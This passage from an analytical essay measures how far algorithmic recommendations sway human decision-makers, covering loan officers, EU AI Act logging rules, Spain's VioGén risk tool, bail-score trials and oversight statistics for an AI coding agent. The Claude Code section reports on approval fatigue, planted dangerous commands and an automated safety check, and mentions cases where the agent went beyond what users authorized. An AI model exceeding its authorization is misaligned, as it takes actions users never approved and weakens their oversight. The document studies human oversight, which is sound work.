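So far, the system has been A in the formula, although Dahl's list of possible actors ends with "other human aggregates". The bank and the company that developed the system are clearly human aggregates, but the system isn't. However, Dahl left out objects only to keep his subject manageable, so their exclusion doesn't show that an object can't have power.

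Mueller, in *Power and Profit in Hierarchical Organisations*, an economist's comparison of companies and bureaucracies, gives the example of a gunman who demands a man's wallet. Suppose the victim is certain that the gunman will shoot if he doesn't get the wallet and won't shoot if he does. Mueller thinks the gunman might then as well be a programmed robot, with no real power to command. The victim makes the only real decision, and the gunman carries out the consequence. In Mueller's view, the gunman has power only if the victim is uncertain about what he will do.

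This is hard to reconcile with Dahl's measure, M. If the victim hands over his wallet because of the threat and would otherwise have kept it, the threat's M is 1, whether a person or a robot makes it. If he is certain that the robot will shoot, he should be more willing to hand over the wallet.

Mueller's argument is more useful for finding the people behind a machine. In another of his examples, two people have known, programmed reactions, and a coin toss decides which of them gets a gun. Mueller says any power lies with whoever tosses the coin, or with a fate that knows how it will land. By the same reasoning, any power in the bank would lie with the people who chose the system and decided how to use it.

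His emphasis on uncertainty also points to the bank. The system does nothing to Dora if she ignores it, but she can't predict how the bank will treat her if she overrides a recommendation to refuse and the borrower then defaults. If she follows the system because of this worry, the bank has power over her and exercises it through the recommendation.

The developer may have a different kind of power. Mueller describes the sociologist Michel Crozier's study of a French state monopoly, where only the mechanics knew how to repair the machines. The operators depended on the mechanics to meet their quotas, and even the supervisors couldn't control them. Blueprints kept disappearing from the factory. A bank that can't find out why its system recommends refusal depends on the developer in a similar way, whether or not anyone is deliberately withholding the explanation.

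For the calculation, it matters more which act we choose than whom we name as A. If the act is showing Dora a recommendation to refuse, M is 0.45 whether we attribute the act to the system or to the bank. We get a different number only if we choose a different act:

- **The developer changes the cutoff.** An update leads the system to recommend refusal for 40 applications that it would previously have recommended approving, and Dora refuses 25 more of them as a result. The developer has changed 25 decisions without ever meeting her. To detect this, the log has to record which version of the system was running.
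- **The bank adds a rule.** It requires a manager's signature for every override, and Dora makes 50 overrides instead of the 120 she would have made without the rule. The recommendations are the same in both cases, so the difference of 70 is an effect of the rule. If the rule applied throughout the log, a researcher could easily attribute this effect to the system.

On balance, it seems best to treat the bank as the actor and the system as its means, because the bank controls the things that give a recommendation its weight, such as the officer's job, the rules about overrides and what happens by default. European law takes a similar approach. The definitions in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, an annotated copy of one article of the European Union's AI Act, describe an AI system as producing outputs that can influence its environment. But the Act puts its duties on organizations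 and people, mainly the "provider", who develops a system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, and the "deployer", who uses it under its own authority.

Naming the bank as A is awkward when the system has learned to recommend refusal for applicants from one district and nobody at the bank or the developer knows or wants this. If Dora follows the recommendation, Dahl's 1957 measure counts the effect, but his 1976 definition doesn't, because nobody wanted it. Anyone looking for such unintended effects should therefore use the 1957 version, and may as well call the system A.

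### Power over loans and power over people

Clara and Dora have the same effect on loans, but the system affects Clara very differently from Dora. Riker's committee of three helps to distinguish power over outcomes from power over people, because each member scored 1/3 on the Shapley-Shubik index and zero on Dahl's measure.

A bank could form this committee from two officers and a system. Each votes on every application without seeing the other votes, and the majority decides. The system then has as much power over loans as either officer, but it has no power over the officers.

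Now suppose the bank shows the system's decision to both officers before they vote, and they always follow it. The Shapley-Shubik index still assigns 1/3 to each of the three voters, because it depends only on the voting rule. But the bank's decision now always matches the system's, and the system has power over each officer to the extent that she would have voted differently without seeing its decision.

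Usually, a single officer has the final word. The Shapley-Shubik index then gives her 1 and the system 0, whether she is Clara, Dora or someone who has never overridden a recommendation. A bank that says a human makes every decision is correct in the sense that its rules give the officer the final word, but this would be just as true if she approved every recommendation without reading it.

The two kinds of power also don't add up to a fixed total, so a 5% override rate doesn't mean that the human has 5% of the power and the machine has 95%. The system has no power over Clara's decisions. In the 950 cases where she agreed with it, removing either her or the system alone would have left the outcome the same, as with the party leader and the donor who each threatened the same senator.

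Riker preferred to define power in terms of outcomes. This has a practical advantage for someone with a decision log, because the log shows the 50 changed outcomes if the default rule is known. But determining whether the officer exercises her own judgment still requires the concept of power over people, because Clara and Dora differ only in how the system affects them.

### What European law requires

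The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires logs for "high-risk" AI systems. These include most systems that assess whether a person is creditworthy, so the Act covers the bank's system if the applicants are individuals.

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These include events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it goes on the market, and monitoring its operation. The article doesn't mention overrides or what a person thought before seeing the system's output.

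A regulator could argue that overrides are relevant to monitoring, since a sudden increase might reveal a fault. This argument is harder to make for the officer's earlier view. Software can record that view only if it prompts her to enter it, and the article doesn't require such a prompt.

Article 12 is more specific about systems for remote biometric identification, such as those that match faces in camera footage against a database. Their logs must at least include when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. Even this list, the most detailed in the article, doesn't include whether the people who checked a match disagreed with the system.

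Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard, override or reverse its output. For remote biometric identification, at least two people generally have to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. These rules let people override the system, but Article 14 doesn't require a record of whether they do. Clara and Dora can both override the system, and their logs are identical.

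The Act also requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, a law firm's copy of the article). Article 26(6) contains the same minimum, according to FireTail's *Article 12 and the Logging Mandate* (2026), a security company's guide. Six months may be too short to be of much use to a researcher. If Dora gradually stopped overriding the system over two years, and the bank deleted its logs after six months, nobody could compare her early decisions with her later ones.

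FireTail also thinks notes written by someone who periodically reviews a system's outputs don't count as automatic logging. If regulators agree, an officer's written reasons wouldn't satisfy the requirement, although the bank could still keep them.

None of these duties applies yet. For systems such as credit scoring, they were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI systems in products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The regulation attributes the postponement to the late arrival of technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

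Some systems may never have to comply. The duties apply to systems already in use when they take effect only if the design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Under the AI Act, a private bank that installed its system in 2026 and never significantly changed its design could therefore keep using it without these logs.

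The amendments didn't change what the logs must contain. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists no changes to Articles 12, 14, 19 or 26. It does include a new power for the European Commission to limit several requirements, including those on logging and oversight. That power covers only AI in products whose own safety rules give at least equal protection, so it wouldn't affect a credit-scoring system.

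The European Union also expects the Commission to publish guidelines on how to apply the articles on logging, oversight and deployers' duties. The Commission could use them to recommend recording overrides, which most software could probably do already by comparing two fields. Recording the officer's unassisted view would take more work, because the bank would have to redesign her screen so that she enters a decision before she sees the recommendation.

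## What override rates have shown in practice

Published figures show how often Spanish police officers and users of the coding program Claude Code accept what a system proposes. Neither set of figures includes what the same people would have decided on their own. Clara and Dora had the same override rate although the system affected only one of them, so we need other evidence to explain a rate.

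### Spain's VioGén

Since 2007, Spain's Interior Ministry has used VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again after she reports him. An officer answers a list of questions, such as whether the man has threatened to kill her. The software adds up the weighted answers and assigns a risk level, which determines the protection police must give the woman. According to Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), officers keep the assigned level in 95% of cases, an override rate of about 5%. They can raise the level but not lower it.

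Eticas, an organization that audits algorithms, took the percentage from a 2014 study by Jorge Zurita Bayona rather than counting the overrides itself, and gives it without the number of cases. *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, by González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, lists Zurita Bayona as a collaborator. López Ossorio helped develop VioGén, so the figure seems to come from someone close to the system's developers. The figure also predates the 2019 version of the form that Eticas audited. The Markup warned in *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) that the Eticas report relied on limited data.

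Ten years after Zurita Bayona's study, Spanish officials still gave a figure of about 95%, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). Either officers' behavior had hardly changed, or the officials were repeating an old number.

Eticas also writes that 95% of police officers chose not to alter the score, and concludes that they are delegating their agency to the system. But the original figure is a share of cases, not officers. If 100 officers each handle 20 cases and each raises the level in one, 95% of the levels stay the same even though every officer has overridden the system.

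The rule against lowering the level makes the 95% even harder to interpret. Suppose that, in 1,000 cases, officers would choose a higher level than VioGén in 50 and a lower one in 150. They can override the system only in the first 50, so the log shows 95% acceptance even though they agree with it in only 80% of cases. The loan officer's 5% override rate covered disagreements in both directions, so we can't compare it directly with VioGén's.

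### Why officers might keep the score

Officers may simply agree with VioGén. They fill in the form themselves, so the system works from facts they already know. An officer who has just recorded death threats, a weapon and a recent separation probably expects a high risk level before the software assigns one.

Officers may also defer to the software. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports critics' complaints that few police officers have training in gender-based violence and that some of those without it rely blindly on the software. López Ossorio told ABC News that officers who have a lot of experience with the tool tend to trust its result. Their trust fits both explanations, because they may have learned that the scores are usually right or may have stopped checking them.

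Officers may also rely on the score because they lack time. Eticas cites a 2020 report that officers relied on it more when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload, but says it has no data on how workload affects women's protection. Comparing the same officers in busy and quiet weeks would be a better test than the pandemic alone, which also changed the cases that reached the police.

Officers may fear blame for overriding. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a Spanish court's September 2020 ruling against the Interior Ministry. A woman had reported her husband to the Civil Guard, one of Spain's national police forces, and asked for a protection order. VioGén rated her risk as low, and the officers changed the rating to negligible without further inquiries. The court found that they had not protected her properly.

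Either the rule against lowering the level did not yet apply to these officers, or it did not stop them. They overrode the system, but apparently without thinking much about the case. Their decision would count as one override, the same as a decision based on a careful interview.

An officer who hears about this ruling has a reason not to lower a score. He also has a reason to raise scores, because if a man kills a woman the police had rated as low risk, people will ask why the officer didn't raise her score. Fear of blame therefore explains a low rate of upward overrides only if officers expect the score to protect them from criticism. The override rate can't show whether the score does protect them, though disciplinary records might.

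According to The Star, the New York Times looked at a judicial review of 98 killings and found that VioGén had rated 55 of the women as negligible or low risk. This is 56%, compared with 87% of all active cases in 2021 in the figures Eticas reproduces, so VioGén seems to have had some ability to identify women in greater danger. We also can't tell from these killings whether the score made officers underestimate the danger to those 55 women, because we don't know how officers would have rated them without it.

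### Influence that the override count misses

Officers can also affect the risk level through their answers on the form. The Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), which sets the current rules, requires officers to complete the form themselves and allows them to redo it as often as necessary before sending their report to the court, within 72 hours. Only the last version goes into the report.

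Suppose VioGén rates a woman's risk as low, and the officer thinks this is wrong. He interviews a neighbor, learns about earlier threats, and changes one answer from "unknown" to "yes". The software now rates her risk as medium, and he accepts the new level. He has changed the result without an override, so people can have considerable influence even when the override rate is low.

An officer could also choose his answers to get the level he wants. He could even lower the level this way, which the rules don't allow him to do directly. There is no published figure for how often either kind of change happens. If the ministry keeps the earlier versions of each form, a researcher could compare them with the final version and check whether officers gathered new information in between.

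The 2025 rules took effect on 30 June, together with a new version of the software, VioGén-2. Officers still can't lower the risk level, and they can raise it only because of signs of danger that the form's questions don't cover. The ministry abolished the "negligible" level, partly because some women rated negligible were later seriously attacked. VioGén-2 has four levels: low, medium, high and extreme.

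This change could lower the override rate without any change in officers' judgment. An officer who would once have raised a case from negligible to low no longer has to, because the software now starts at low. Anyone comparing rates from before and after June 2025 would have to remove these cases first.

Even a low override rate can involve many people. By January 2025, police had made more than 7.1 million assessments with VioGén. If they raised the risk level in 5% of them, they did so about 355,000 times. The 5% rate is uncertain because the old figure may cover only some kinds of assessment.

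Outside researchers can't check much of this. Martínez Garay (2025) reports in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* that the public data on VioGén are too limited for a reliable external evaluation. She and her colleagues recommend following the example of Catalonia, whose government publishes anonymized data on RisCanvi, a system that estimates how likely prisoners are to reoffend.

Better data on later attacks wouldn't fully settle whether officers were right to raise a score. Martínez Garay and her colleagues found that many women with high scores suffer no further attack, and think police protection is probably part of the reason. If an officer raises a woman's score and nobody attacks her, the officer may have been too cautious, or the added protection may have prevented an attack.

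### The cost of using a right

An officer may disagree with a score and still leave it unchanged because changing it is too much trouble. This trouble is part of B's cost of refusing. Harsanyi added that cost to Dahl's measure, along with A's cost of influencing B. Dahl learned of Harsanyi's two 1962 articles on these costs too late to use them in *Who Governs?*, but Baldwin notes that Dahl made a point of recommending them in an appendix.

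Dahl's M doesn't include either cost. Suppose a recommendation has an M of 0.5 at two banks. Officers at the first follow it because overriding means filling in a long form, while officers at the second follow it because overriding could get them fired. The effect on their decisions is the same, but the second bank has a much stronger hold on its officers, because an officer at the first who felt strongly about a case could fill in the form and override the recommendation.

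In Spain, raising a case from medium to high risk creates extra work for the police officer. He has to ensure that someone reassesses it within 7 days instead of 30, and the higher level requires more police protection. If his unit can't provide that protection, he has to record the problem in VioGén and tell the people who can assign more staff.

The ministry also has a reason to leave most scores alone. Eticas reports that VioGén's developers set the boundaries between levels partly to fit the resources available for protection. Every time an officer raises a level, the police have to find resources that the developers didn't plan for. To discourage this, the ministry would have to pay supervisors to review the changes and accept that some women would get too little protection.

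A simple example shows how much the time an override takes could matter. An officer handles 1,000 cases and thinks the level is too low in 100 of them. She would be willing to spend up to half an hour changing it in 50 of these cases, up to two hours in another 30, and up to a whole day in the last 20.

| Extra work for each override | Overrides | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 100 | 10% |
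| 1 hour | 50 | 5% |
| 3 hours | 20 | 2% |

Her opinions and her formal right to override are the same in every row. If we saw only the 5%, we would count 50 silent disagreements as agreement.

A required written justification works the same way, because it adds work to overriding and none to accepting. A bank could find out how many disagreements it suppresses by dropping the requirement for a few months while the applications stay much the same. A sharp increase in overrides would suggest that officers had been disagreeing all along. If the rate stayed the same, the effort of writing probably does not explain it.

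### Approving an AI agent's actions

Claude Code, made by the company Anthropic, is an AI agent, meaning it can take actions, such as running commands and changing files, as well as suggest them. Anthropic published figures on how people supervise it in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

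| What the person can do | How often people do it | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse an action when the program asks permission | 7% of prompts in an earlier figure, 3% in August 2026 | Not given |
| Reject a plan that the program presents for approval | 39% of plans | Not given |
| Interrupt the program while it works | 5% of turns for new users, about 9% for experienced ones | Part of a study of millions of interactions |
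| Refuse a dangerous command planted in a test | 13.6% of testers | 1,053 |

(A turn starts when the program begins working and ends when it stops.)

Anthropic compiled the first three rates from its own records and hired a research vendor to run the test. It used the results to argue for replacing most permission prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that the prompts worked badly.

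Anthropic thinks approval rates of 93% and 97% suggest "approval fatigue", in which people see so many prompts that they stop reading them. It also accepts that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. We can't tell from a high approval rate which of these explains it. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts are for dangerous commands, and two users each approve 97% of the prompts. A careful user refuses all 10 dangerous commands, along with 20 harmless ones she doesn't want. A careless user refuses 30 prompts at random, which include an average of 0.3 dangerous commands.

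The test was more informative because the researchers knew which command was dangerous. The 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt was changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it. The other 910 accepted it, and Raees and Papangelis call this kind of acceptance of a bad proposal over-reliance.

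Probably few of these 910 people had read the command and judged it safe. But they weren't working on their own projects, so some may have noticed the danger and not cared. People with their own files at stake would probably be more careful, though the test can't show by how much.

The testers also refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop fits fatigue better than a settled belief that the program is reliable. Alternatively, testers who read carefully may have worked more slowly and answered fewer prompts, so that a larger share of the late responses came from people who had been clicking through from the start. Following the same testers through several planted commands would help separate these explanations, although seeing the first planted command might make them more careful.

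The approval rate also leaves out actions that no longer trigger a prompt. By August 2026, 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or told the program not to ask again about shell commands (instructions typed directly to the operating system). A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed. A user who tells the program not to ask again makes one decision that may cover thousands of later actions, none of which counts as an approval or a refusal.

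The refusal rate fell from 7% to 3% between Anthropic's two figures. If people mostly turned off prompts for safe commands, the remaining prompts should be riskier, and the rate should have risen. The drop might reflect growing fatigue, but Claude may also have proposed fewer bad actions, and the two figures may not cover the same kinds of users.

### Rejected plans and interruptions

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its individual actions. Someone who has corrected a plan may have good reason to approve the actions that carry it out, so the low rejection rate for actions doesn't show that users have little influence over the result.

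Harsanyi's costs may also explain part of the difference. A mistaken plan can waste an hour of work, so users have reason to read plans carefully. Approving a single command takes a keystroke, while refusing it usually means deciding what the program should do instead. Users might therefore reject plans much more often than commands even if they trust both equally.

But the 39% doesn't measure people's influence either. Suppose a user rejects two plans and accepts a third that is almost the same as the first. Her rejection rate is 67%, although she has changed very little. She may then approve a command that wasn't in the plan and that deletes her files. To measure her influence on the work, we would have to compare the first plan with what the program finally did, and find out whether her objections caused the differences.

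Interruptions pose a similar problem. New users let the program run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who have used it 750 times. The more experienced users also interrupt it more often. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for problems instead of approving each step.

This is plausible, since people who have turned off approvals have to interrupt to stop something. But the figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was using the program heavily, and may have supervised it differently from the start. Following these heavy users from their first sessions would show whether their supervision changed.

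Anthropic also looked at why people interrupt, using Claude to classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions:

- In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction.
- In 17%, the program was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much.
- In 7%, the user had received enough help to continue alone, and in another 7% wanted to take the next step personally.
- In 5%, the user changed the requirements.

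If these shares also apply to experienced users, only about 3 of their 9 interruptions per 100 turns provide context or correct something. Someone who stops a program because it is slow affects what happens next, but doesn't necessarily disagree with what the program was doing. A higher interruption rate could mean only that the program has become slower.

Human influence can also increase without any interruptions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. When it stops itself, it offers the user a choice between approaches 35% of the time. A user who chooses the second approach may change the whole project without overriding anything.

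Fewer interventions can also mean that a system needs less correction. Among Anthropic's own employees, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same period, the program's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled, which makes it less likely that the employees had merely become careless. They may also have learned to give clearer instructions, which would have shifted their influence earlier without reducing it.

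### When the system checks itself

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making the automated check, called auto mode, the default instead of permission prompts for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans. In October, it announced that it would do the same in most Claude apps. The check blocks actions it classifies as risky, and Claude then usually looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval.

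In the vendor's test, the check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. It missed only 6 that testers had refused. These results are good evidence that the check would have protected most of these testers better than they protected themselves. But in an earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized. Anthropic acknowledged that someone who carefully reviews every action might be worse off with the check.

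The change also makes Claude Code's approval rate a less useful measure of human influence. With auto mode on, people no longer decide on most routine actions, and some of the prompts they still see come after the check has blocked several actions. They may refuse a much larger share of the remaining prompts than the 3% they refused before, even if they have less influence over the work overall.

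## Experiments that reveal the unassisted decision

Clara and Dora had identical logs because neither log contained what the officer would have decided without the system. A bank can find this out by withholding the recommendation in randomly chosen cases, asking for the officer's judgment before showing it, or inserting recommendations it knows are wrong. If it can't experiment, it can compare decisions on cases just above and just below the score at which the recommendation changes.

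Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, use a notation that makes the missing information easy to see. Each case has three possible decisions:

- D(0) is what the human decides alone.
- D(1) is what the human decides after seeing the recommendation.
- R is the recommendation, which would be the decision if the system acted alone.

A log contains R and D(1), and an override is a case in which they differ. If 1 stands for refusing a loan, the power of a recommendation to refuse is

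M = P(D(1) = 1, given that R = 1) − P(D(0) = 1, given that R = 1)

Both probabilities cover the same applications, those the system recommends refusing. The result is still 0.45 for Dora and zero for Clara.

### Withholding the recommendation at random

To estimate this M, a bank could run the following experiment:

1. The system produces and stores a recommendation for every application.
2. A random draw determines whether the officer sees it.
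3. The officer decides every application.
4. A researcher takes the applications with the same stored recommendation and compares the decisions made with and without it on the screen.

Suppose the system recommends refusing 400 applications, and Dora's bank shows her the recommendation for a randomly chosen half of them. She refuses 190 of the 200 applications where she sees the recommendation and 100 of the other 200. Her refusal rate is 0.95 with the recommendation and 0.50 without it, a difference of 0.45. The applicants' finances no longer confound the comparison, because random selection makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded.

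The bank has to store the recommendations it withholds. Otherwise the researcher could compare only overall refusal rates, where the effects of recommending refusal and recommending approval would partly cancel out.

Detecting a small effect requires many cases. If an officer would refuse half of the applications on her own, the bank needs about 1,600 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point increase in her refusal rate.

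The main weakness of this design is that an officer who sees half of the recommendations can learn from them. If she notices that the system always recommends refusal after two missed payments, she may start applying that rule herself when no recommendation is shown. The experiment then measures the effect of one more recommendation on an officer who has already learned from earlier ones. The bank could avoid this by withholding all recommendations at randomly chosen branches, but then it would need many branches, because officers at different branches may differ for other reasons.

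### A risk score in a Wisconsin court

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran what they believe was the first randomized trial of how an algorithmic risk score affects judges' decisions in real criminal cases. Soon after an arrest, a judge there decides whether to require cash bail, a deposit the person must pay to be released before trial. The alternative is a signature bond, a signed promise to return to court.

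The score, called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), rates from 1 to 6 the risk that the person will miss a court date and the risk that they will commit a new crime. It also flags a high risk of violent crime. It uses the person's age and about eight facts about their criminal history, but not race or gender. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation.

In the experiment described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), court staff calculated the PSA for every case. They gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them only if the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk assigned the numbers in order of arrival and nobody else knew which number came next, so prosecutors couldn't choose the cases in which the judge saw the score. With or without the printout, the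 judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job, family or record.

The trial assigned cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyzes interim data on 1,891 cases, about 40% of the total, and includes only each person's first arrest in the study. The judge saw the score in 948 of these cases and not in the other 943. The counts below come from the 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues.

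| What the PSA recommended | Judge decided the same way without seeing it | Judge decided the same way after seeing it | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) | 0.08 |
| Signature bond | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) | 0.03 |
| Either | 659 of 943 (70%) | 716 of 948 (76%) | 0.06 |

The bottom row shows that seeing the PSA increased agreement by 5.6 percentage points. The standard error is 2.0 points, so the true increase is probably between about 2 and 10 points. The 0.03 for signature bonds could easily be due to chance.

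The judge agreed with the PSA in 76% of cases when shown its score and in 70% when not shown it, so this judge was much more like Clara than like Dora. An ordinary log would contain only the cases in which the judge saw the score. From its override rate of 24%, a critic might wrongly conclude that the judge usually deferred to the PSA.

The score seems to have made the judge a little stricter when it recommended cash bail and a little more lenient when it recommended a signature bond. The two effects apparently canceled, because the judge chose a signature bond in 705 cases in each group. A researcher who compared only these totals would have concluded that the score had no effect.

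The trial doesn't show how many individual decisions the score changed. The share is about 6% if seeing the score never moved the judge away from the recommendation, but it could be as high as half if seeing the score often moved the judge toward the recommendation and often away from it.

### Whether the decisions improved

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked whether the score led to better decisions. They considered two kinds of mistake: a signature bond for someone who then commits a new crime, and cash bail for someone who would have committed none on a signature bond. Researchers can't count the second kind directly because they can't observe what someone given cash bail would have done on a signature bond, just as a bank can't find out whether people it refused would have repaid.

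The two groups can still be compared because randomization should give them about the same share of people who would commit no crime on a signature bond. The judge either gives these people a signature bond or unnecessarily requires cash bail. If the share of all cases that end in a signature bond and no crime is one percentage point higher in one group, the share with unnecessary cash bail must be one point lower there.

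The counts in Imai and colleagues' 2020 report show how this works:

| | Score withheld (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |

With the score, signature bonds followed by a new crime fell by about 1.1 points and those not followed by one rose by about 0.7, so unnecessary cash bail fell by about 0.7. In total, mistakes fell by less than 2 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data, adjusted for the details of each case, and also found no significant improvement.

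The score influenced the judge, but there is no good evidence that it helped. More influence might have done harm, because Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that following the PSA in every case would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's own decisions. They got the same result for Llama 3, a language model given the same facts about each person. They present these findings as an illustration of their method, since the full results of the trial may differ.

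### The same score in Utah

*Triage Score* reports a second trial of the PSA, with 9,855 first-arrest cases in four Utah counties. The researchers randomized by person, so if a judge saw someone's score after their first arrest, the judge in any later case would see it too. Judges decided from files, without a hearing.

The Utah judges were much stricter than the PSA, which recommended release without cash bail in about two-thirds of cases. The judges released 18.3% of people this way when they did not see the score and 23.6% when they did. When the PSA recommended release, seeing the score raised the judges' release rate from about 20% to 28%, so M was about 0.08. When the PSA recommended against release, the rate was about 15% without the score and 16% with it, so there is no sign that the score made the judges stricter.

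After seeing the score, the Utah judges went against it in 52% of cases, more than twice the 24% in Dane County. Yet a recommendation to release had about as much power over them as a recommendation of cash bail had over the Dane County judge. Comparing only the override rates would make the PSA seem much less powerful in Utah.

Whether the additional releases were an improvement depends on how bad one thinks cash bail is. Imai and colleagues found that the worse they assumed cash bail to be, the more often decisions made with the score were better than those made without it.

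The answer also depends on how cash bail would have affected each person. Some people would be rearrested only if released without it, some only if the judge required it, some either way and some not at all. An ordinary risk score predicts only what happens after release, so it can't distinguish someone whose rearrest cash bail would prevent from someone who would be rearrested regardless. M is the same whichever of these people the judges released.

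### Asking for a judgment first

A bank can record two decisions on the same case instead of comparing different cases. The officer reads the file and enters a decision, which the software locks. The software then shows her the recommendation, and she enters her final decision. The bank can see each case in which she changed her decision.

Suppose she decides 100 applications this way. Her first decision differs from the recommendation in 30, and she switches to the recommendation in 12 of those, or 40%. Some of these switches may have come from looking at the file twice. To check, the bank can ask her to reconsider another 100 similar applications without showing her any recommendation. If 30 of her first decisions again differ from the stored recommendations and she reverses 3 of them, the advice caused only about 9 of the 12 switches.

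This method assumes that her first decision is the one she would have made if no recommendation were coming. She might instead enter a quick guess because she knows help is coming. She would then switch more often than if she had read the file properly, and the system would appear to have more power than it does.

She may also be reluctant to change an answer once she has committed to it. In the example, she ends up agreeing with 82 of the 100 recommendations: the 70 she agreed with from the start and the 12 she switched to. If she agrees with 95 of 100 similar recommendations when she sees them immediately, then entering a decision first seems to have led her to keep her own decision in 13 more cases. That may be a good reason for a bank to adopt the practice permanently, but it means that the switching rate underestimates the system's power on the ordinary screen. The bank could measure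 the difference by randomly assigning applications to the two screens.

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. Novices have less reason to stick to a first answer, so these studies may overstate how often a loan officer would switch answers.

### Weight of advice

If the officer estimates a number instead of choosing between two options, researchers can measure how far she moves toward the advice:

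weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose she thinks an applicant has a 10% chance of defaulting, the system estimates 30%, and she changes her estimate to 16%. The weight of advice is (16 − 10) ÷ (30 − 10) = 0.3. It would be 0 if she ignored the system and 1 if she adopted its estimate. A negative value means she moved away from the advice.

This measure is undefined when her first estimate equals the advice, so it omits cases where they agreed from the start. It is also unstable when the two are close. If she says 29%, the system says 30% and she settles on 32%, the weight is 3, as much as ten ordinary cases with a weight of 0.3 combined. Researchers often treat values above 1 as 1 and negative values as 0, which solves this problem but hides people who react against advice.

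The same average weight can also result from very different behavior. If ten officers have an average weight of 0.3, each may have moved three-tenths of the way to the system's estimate, or three may have adopted the estimate while seven ignored it.

A high weight of advice doesn't mean that the system changed a decision. Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 15%. In the example above, advice with a weight of only 0.3 turned an approval into a refusal. For another applicant, the officer first estimates 20%, the system's estimate is 60%, and she settles on 56%. The weight is 0.9, but she would have refused him anyway. In Dahl's terms, the measure applies to a different scope, her estimates instead of her decisions.

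### Planting wrong recommendations

When a loan officer agrees with a correct recommendation, she may well have reached the same answer on her own. This is less likely if the recommendation is clearly wrong. A bank could select 400 applicants who obviously qualify for a loan and have the system recommend refusing a randomly chosen 200 of them. The system would show no recommendation for the other 200.

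Suppose the officer refuses 60 of the 200 cases with a planted error in the recommendation and 10 of the 200 cases without a recommendation. Dahl's measure of power, M, is then 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. Using the 30% acceptance rate alone would attribute to the system mistakes that she makes anyway.

In the test of Claude Code, 910 of 1,053 testers approved a dangerous command. The test had no comparison group, but presumably almost none of the testers would have typed that command themselves, so the M of the program's proposal was probably close to the acceptance rate of 0.86.

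This design assumes that people respond to a planted error as they would to any other recommendation. An officer who notices a few absurd recommendations may start checking every recommendation, which lowers the acceptance rate for the rest of the study. Planting fewer errors reduces this risk but makes the study longer. In a working bank, someone also has to correct the planted refusals before the applicants receive them.

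A bigger problem is that the test uses cases with an obvious answer. An officer may catch every planted error and still follow the system on every close call, where she has less reason to trust her own judgment. A low acceptance rate therefore isn't evidence that the system has little power over her ordinary decisions.

If all the recommendations in a test are wrong, an officer who rejects everything gets a perfect score. Raees and Papangelis call rejecting correct advice under-reliance. To detect it, the bank has to include correct recommendations too.

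### Either side of a cutoff

If a bank has only old records, it may be able to use the system's scores. Ben-Michael and colleagues cite earlier studies of algorithms that took this approach, and others that compared places adopting an algorithm at different times.

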